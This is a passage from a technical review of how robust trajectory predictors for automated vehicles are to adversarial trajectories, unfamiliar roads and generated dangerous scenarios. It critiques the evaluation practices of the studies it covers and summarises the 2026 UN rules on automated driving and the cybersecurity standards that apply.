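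Studies also lack a common definition of a successful attack. A sideways deviation of 1.9 m counts as a success for Zhang and colleagues, whose threshold is half a lane width, but not for Li and colleagues, who require 2 m. Li and colleagues' search also stops just past its threshold, while the gradient attacks increase the error as far as their limits allow. Studies on other datasets use different sampling rates, which change how harsh a motion the same bound permits.

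A predictor's input settings affect its accuracy even without an attack. For *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues trained four predictors on Argoverse 2 and varied only the length and sampling rate of the history. The ADE for the best of six predicted paths ranged from 1.31 m to 2.32 m for AutoBot and from 0.73 m to 1.07 m for ADAPT.

Some of that variation may come from training. When Schumann and colleagues trained each model nine times on different splits of the data, AutoBot's results varied widely and Wayformer's hardly varied at all. In a single run, FJMP had looked like the best model for joint forecasts, but across the nine runs it was sometimes better than Wayformer and sometimes worse. Most papers report one run, so a small difference between two predictors may be noise, whether or not they are under attack.

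### Which predictors the tests cover

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models from 2019 to 2021, such as GRIP++, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. The main exceptions are the attacks on Wayformer and ADAPT, and Bai and colleagues' attempt to transfer an attack to Traj-LLM.

Research on ordinary robustness has moved to newer models. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) tests the predictors MTR, EDA, LAformer and BeTop by adding noise or removing road users. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tests MTR, Wayformer, AutoBot and SceneTransformer on unfamiliar scenes. None of the attack studies described so far includes MTR, EDA or BeTop. This gap would be easy to narrow because the *STEP* software already contains MTR and two kinds of attack.

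Robustness results from older models don't necessarily apply to new ones. ADAPT and AutoBot reacted very differently in the same test, and a low error on unperturbed inputs (clean error) doesn't predict how a model will react to an attack. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), three kinds of model trained on recorded intersection traffic all had very small clean errors but differed in their sensitivity to attack. The similar clean errors don't justify the paper's conclusion that model capacity wasn't the cause, since a larger network can fit the data equally well and still react more strongly to a small shift in its input.

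### What a sound test reports

Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 papers that evaluate or improve robustness in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*. Most of the papers relied on ADE and FDE, which were designed for ordinary conditions and don't show whether an error has consequences. Researchers also tended to evaluate a predictor on the same measure they had set out to improve, although improving one measure can worsen another. They recommend comparing several predictors on several datasets and testing defences in combination. *STEP* has since provided much of the software for this, but researchers have still mostly tested defences one group at a time.

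A robustness test should also report a predictor's error on unaltered scenes, because a poor predictor can look robust when it has little accuracy to lose. Navarro and colleagues compared Wayformer with a simple baseline that uses no information about the map or other road users. When they changed the scenes, the baseline's final error (for the best of six predicted paths) rose by 12% and Wayformer's by 21%, but the baseline's error on the changed scenes was 12.8 m and Wayformer's was 2.9 m. Defended predictors need the same check, because Hagenus and colleagues found that training on altered data tends to make forecasts worse in normal conditions. Since results vary between training runs, each model should be trained and tested more than once.

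**Perturbation size and drivability.** A model's error under attack is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the distance the positions moved, the sampling rate, and the acceleration and curvature the path requires, which Schumann and colleagues' realism measures cover. Reporting the error at several perturbation bounds is better than reporting it at one. Only a comparison across bounds showed that something other than the attack may be responsible for AutoBot's large error in *STEP*.

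Two control experiments that need little computation would help to find the cause of the error under attack. The first passes the unaltered path through all the processing that the attack uses, such as rebuilding the path from control inputs, and measures the error again. The second applies random shifts of the same size as the attack's. If either experiment produces most of the error seen under attack, the search for a harmful path has added little.

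Altering a car's past can make its recorded future impossible for the car to reach, as Schumann and colleagues objected. A test should therefore alter the future along with the past, or at least leave the car's current state unchanged. It should also report how far the altered car's own future departs from the recorded one, since even a perfect forecast would be off by that distance when scored against the recording.

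Robustness tests should include an attacker who knows the defence, because a defence that works only while it is secret may fail as soon as someone studies the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a smoothing filter without gradients would offer little extra protection, since an attacker who knows the filter could replace it with a similar one that has gradients.

Simple checks can expose an attack that is too weak to test a defence. One warning sign is an error that falls when the perturbation bound grows, as ADAPT's did with randomised smoothing. Another is a search without gradients that beats a gradient attack under the same limits, which probably means the gradients are misleading.

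**Closed-loop consequences.** The test should let the ego vehicle replan, then count the outcomes. The count must include crashes that occur without the attack and those that occur only with the defence switched on. When no planner is available, planning-aware metrics are a less demanding substitute.

A robustness test also has to cover enough scenes. Distinguishing a collision rate of 5% from one of 7% takes about 2,200 scenes per condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same scenes. Cao and colleagues used 150 scenes.

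None of the attacks on separate predictors described so far meets all of these requirements. AdvDO has a closed-loop test, but its main version doesn't keep the recorded future trajectory reachable. Schumann and colleagues' 2025 attack controls the future trajectory but has no closed-loop test.

### Changing the scene without an attacker

A predictor can also fail in scenes that nobody has tampered with. Hagenus and colleagues describe two ways to look for such failures. Researchers can select unusual recordings, such as near misses or traffic from another country, or alter ordinary recordings to imitate faults and unfamiliar roads.

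Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, imitated three faults seen in a real vehicle: a missing map, late detection and noise. These faults increased prediction errors by up to 1,445%. Late detection can cause large errors because a straight-line predictor can't estimate a car's speed from a single position. It therefore forecasts that a car travelling at 10 m/s will stand still, and after six seconds the forecast is 60 m off. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues add that training on such faults doesn't guarantee robustness to others, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong on a road.

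Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues changed the shape of the road in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2022). Their method bends a recorded road and the paths on it together, within physical limits, and searches for bends that make the predictor forecast a path off the road. They found such bends for more than 60% of the scenes they started from, and they also found real roads with similar shapes. This is partly a worst-case test because it searches for harmful bends, but the resulting roads could exist, and the predictor can fail on them without a hostile driver.

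Navarro and colleagues test predictors on unaltered roads. They convert the map of each Waymo scene into a graph, group scenes with similar graphs, and keep the most distinctive groups out of training. A predictor might train on busy city streets with many crossings and then be tested on a fast, straight road with few. A second test holds back the 15% of scenes that are most safety-relevant for the ego vehicle. A third holds back the 15% with the most background road users, who have no influence on the ego vehicle. This test also removes those users, which ideally shouldn't change the forecast.

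They sum up the results in a stability score. For each error measure *m* in a set *M*, it compares a predictor trained on an ordinary random split (*u*) with the same predictor trained on the special split (*b*), on familiar and on held-out scenes:

$$r = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\sqrt{\frac{m^{u}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{b}_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{u}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{b}_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

A score of 1 means no loss of performance. In the test with background road users removed, MTR scored 0.99, Wayformer 0.92 and AutoBot 0.82. The collision rate accounts for much of this difference. It fell by 39% for MTR on the held-out scenes, probably because there were fewer cars to collide with. The scores recalculated from the other four measures are 0.93 for MTR and 0.86 for both Wayformer and AutoBot. Combined scores are convenient, but the separate measures have to be published with them.

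Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per test and attributed every difference in results to the change in scenes. The variation between training runs reported in *STEP* makes that attribution doubtful for small differences, especially for AutoBot.

Other road users can make a predictor less accurate even without hostile intent. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, removing some of the surrounding road users lowered BeTop's ADE from 0.99 m to 0.91 m, while removing all of them raised it to 1.22 m. BeTop evidently needed information about some road users, but information about others made its predictions worse.

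Testing a model on unfamiliar roads helps show how much attacks matter compared with other sources of error. On the rounD roundabouts, the strongest attack by Schumann and colleagues raised ADAPT's error by 34%. Training ADAPT on Argoverse 2 instead of rounD raised its error by 76%, to 3.06 m, without any attack. The same change raised Wayformer's error from 1.36 m to 3.21 m. A developer with limited time might reasonably deal with unfamiliar roads first. Fine-tuning on a small amount of rounD data brought both models back to about the accuracy they had when trained on rounD alone.

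Navarro and colleagues also argue that attacks can be misleading, because a drop in accuracy may reflect implausible simulated motion more than a weakness in the model. This criticism is fair for the 2022 attacks that moved positions independently, but weaker for attacks on control inputs. Natural tests still can't replace attacks. If a predictor passes 3,000 randomly drawn scenes without a failure, its failure rate in similar traffic is probably below 0.1%, but an attacker can search for scenes deliberately and needs only one that causes a failure. A successful attack proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often traffic would produce it.

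### Generating dangerous traffic

Scenario generators create situations that are dangerous for the ego vehicle, often by making another car cause a crash. They are meant mainly to test the whole driving system, not only the predictor.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) starts from a recorded scene and changes the paths of other vehicles to cause collisions or uncomfortable driving, while keeping those paths physically feasible. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, which trains a generative model on recorded traffic, then searches the model's latent space for codes that produce risky scenes, such as imminent collisions.

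Cao and colleagues dispute that such scenes are realistic, showing examples from STRIVE in which cars drive on the wrong side of the road. They consider the problem fundamental because nearly all driving datasets contain only safe traffic, so a model trained on them has little basis for generating believable dangerous traffic. Rempe and colleagues, by contrast, use the learned model to keep the scenes plausible. They also run a second search, for a path that would have avoided the crash, so they can discard scenes in which no planner could have succeeded.

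Cao and colleagues' examples show that STRIVE can produce odd scenes, but not how often it does. Their argument about safe data also applies to methods that make small changes to recordings, including their own. Such methods stay close to safe traffic, so they will seldom produce a wrong-way driver, although wrong-way drivers exist. Whether an unlikely scene is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Such a scene would distort an estimate of how often a vehicle will crash. But a test of whether the vehicle can cope with a wrong-way driver only needs a path that a car could drive and a way out for the ego vehicle.

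The two lines of research overlap more than the dispute suggests. Cao and colleagues took the vehicle limits in AdvDO from AdvSim and one of their two planners from STRIVE.

A crash in a generated scene doesn't show whether the predictor missed the danger or the planner responded badly to a good forecast. To find out, testers can rerun the scene and give the planner the true future instead of the forecast. If the vehicle still crashes, a better predictor would not have prevented the crash.

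### What rules and standards require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes two instruments and calls them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology. One is a UN Regulation for cars, buses and goods vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries implement through their own laws.

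Both concern the driving system as a whole. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, the technical regulation requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system can safely handle the entire driving task. This summary mentions no separate test for a predictor and no perturbation bound, so evidence about attacks would go in the safety case, if the manufacturer or the authority thought it relevant. That evidence would have to come from simulations or track tests designed for the purpose, because ordinary road trials would almost never include an adversarial trajectory.

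UN News (2026) reports that an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This suggests showing people the altered paths and asking them where the car will go, which the attack studies described so far have not done. If careful drivers also expect a lane change, the predictor has done no worse than the standard requires.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may refer to different instruments. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, describes how countries can still object to the UN Regulation or decline to apply it, which fits the later date. If that date applies to the Regulation, Regulation 185 was adopted but not yet in force in early December 2026. China is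 already writing mandatory national standards based on the technical regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will set more detailed requirements for vehicles that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a person ready to take over.

Deliberate attacks fit better under cybersecurity rules. UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system and to assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard also from 2021, sets out how to manage those risks during a vehicle's life. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. These documents mainly govern how manufacturers work, and manufacturers choose the tests for a particular neural network.

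An adversarial trajectory is hard to classify under rules of this kind, because the attacker doesn't break into any system or send false data. The sensors measure the car's position correctly, but the predictor makes a wrong forecast from it. A manufacturer could treat this as a cybersecurity risk, as a weakness in an AI component, or as neither. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2024), a European review, discusses cybersecurity audits together with protocols for testing the robustness of predictive systems.
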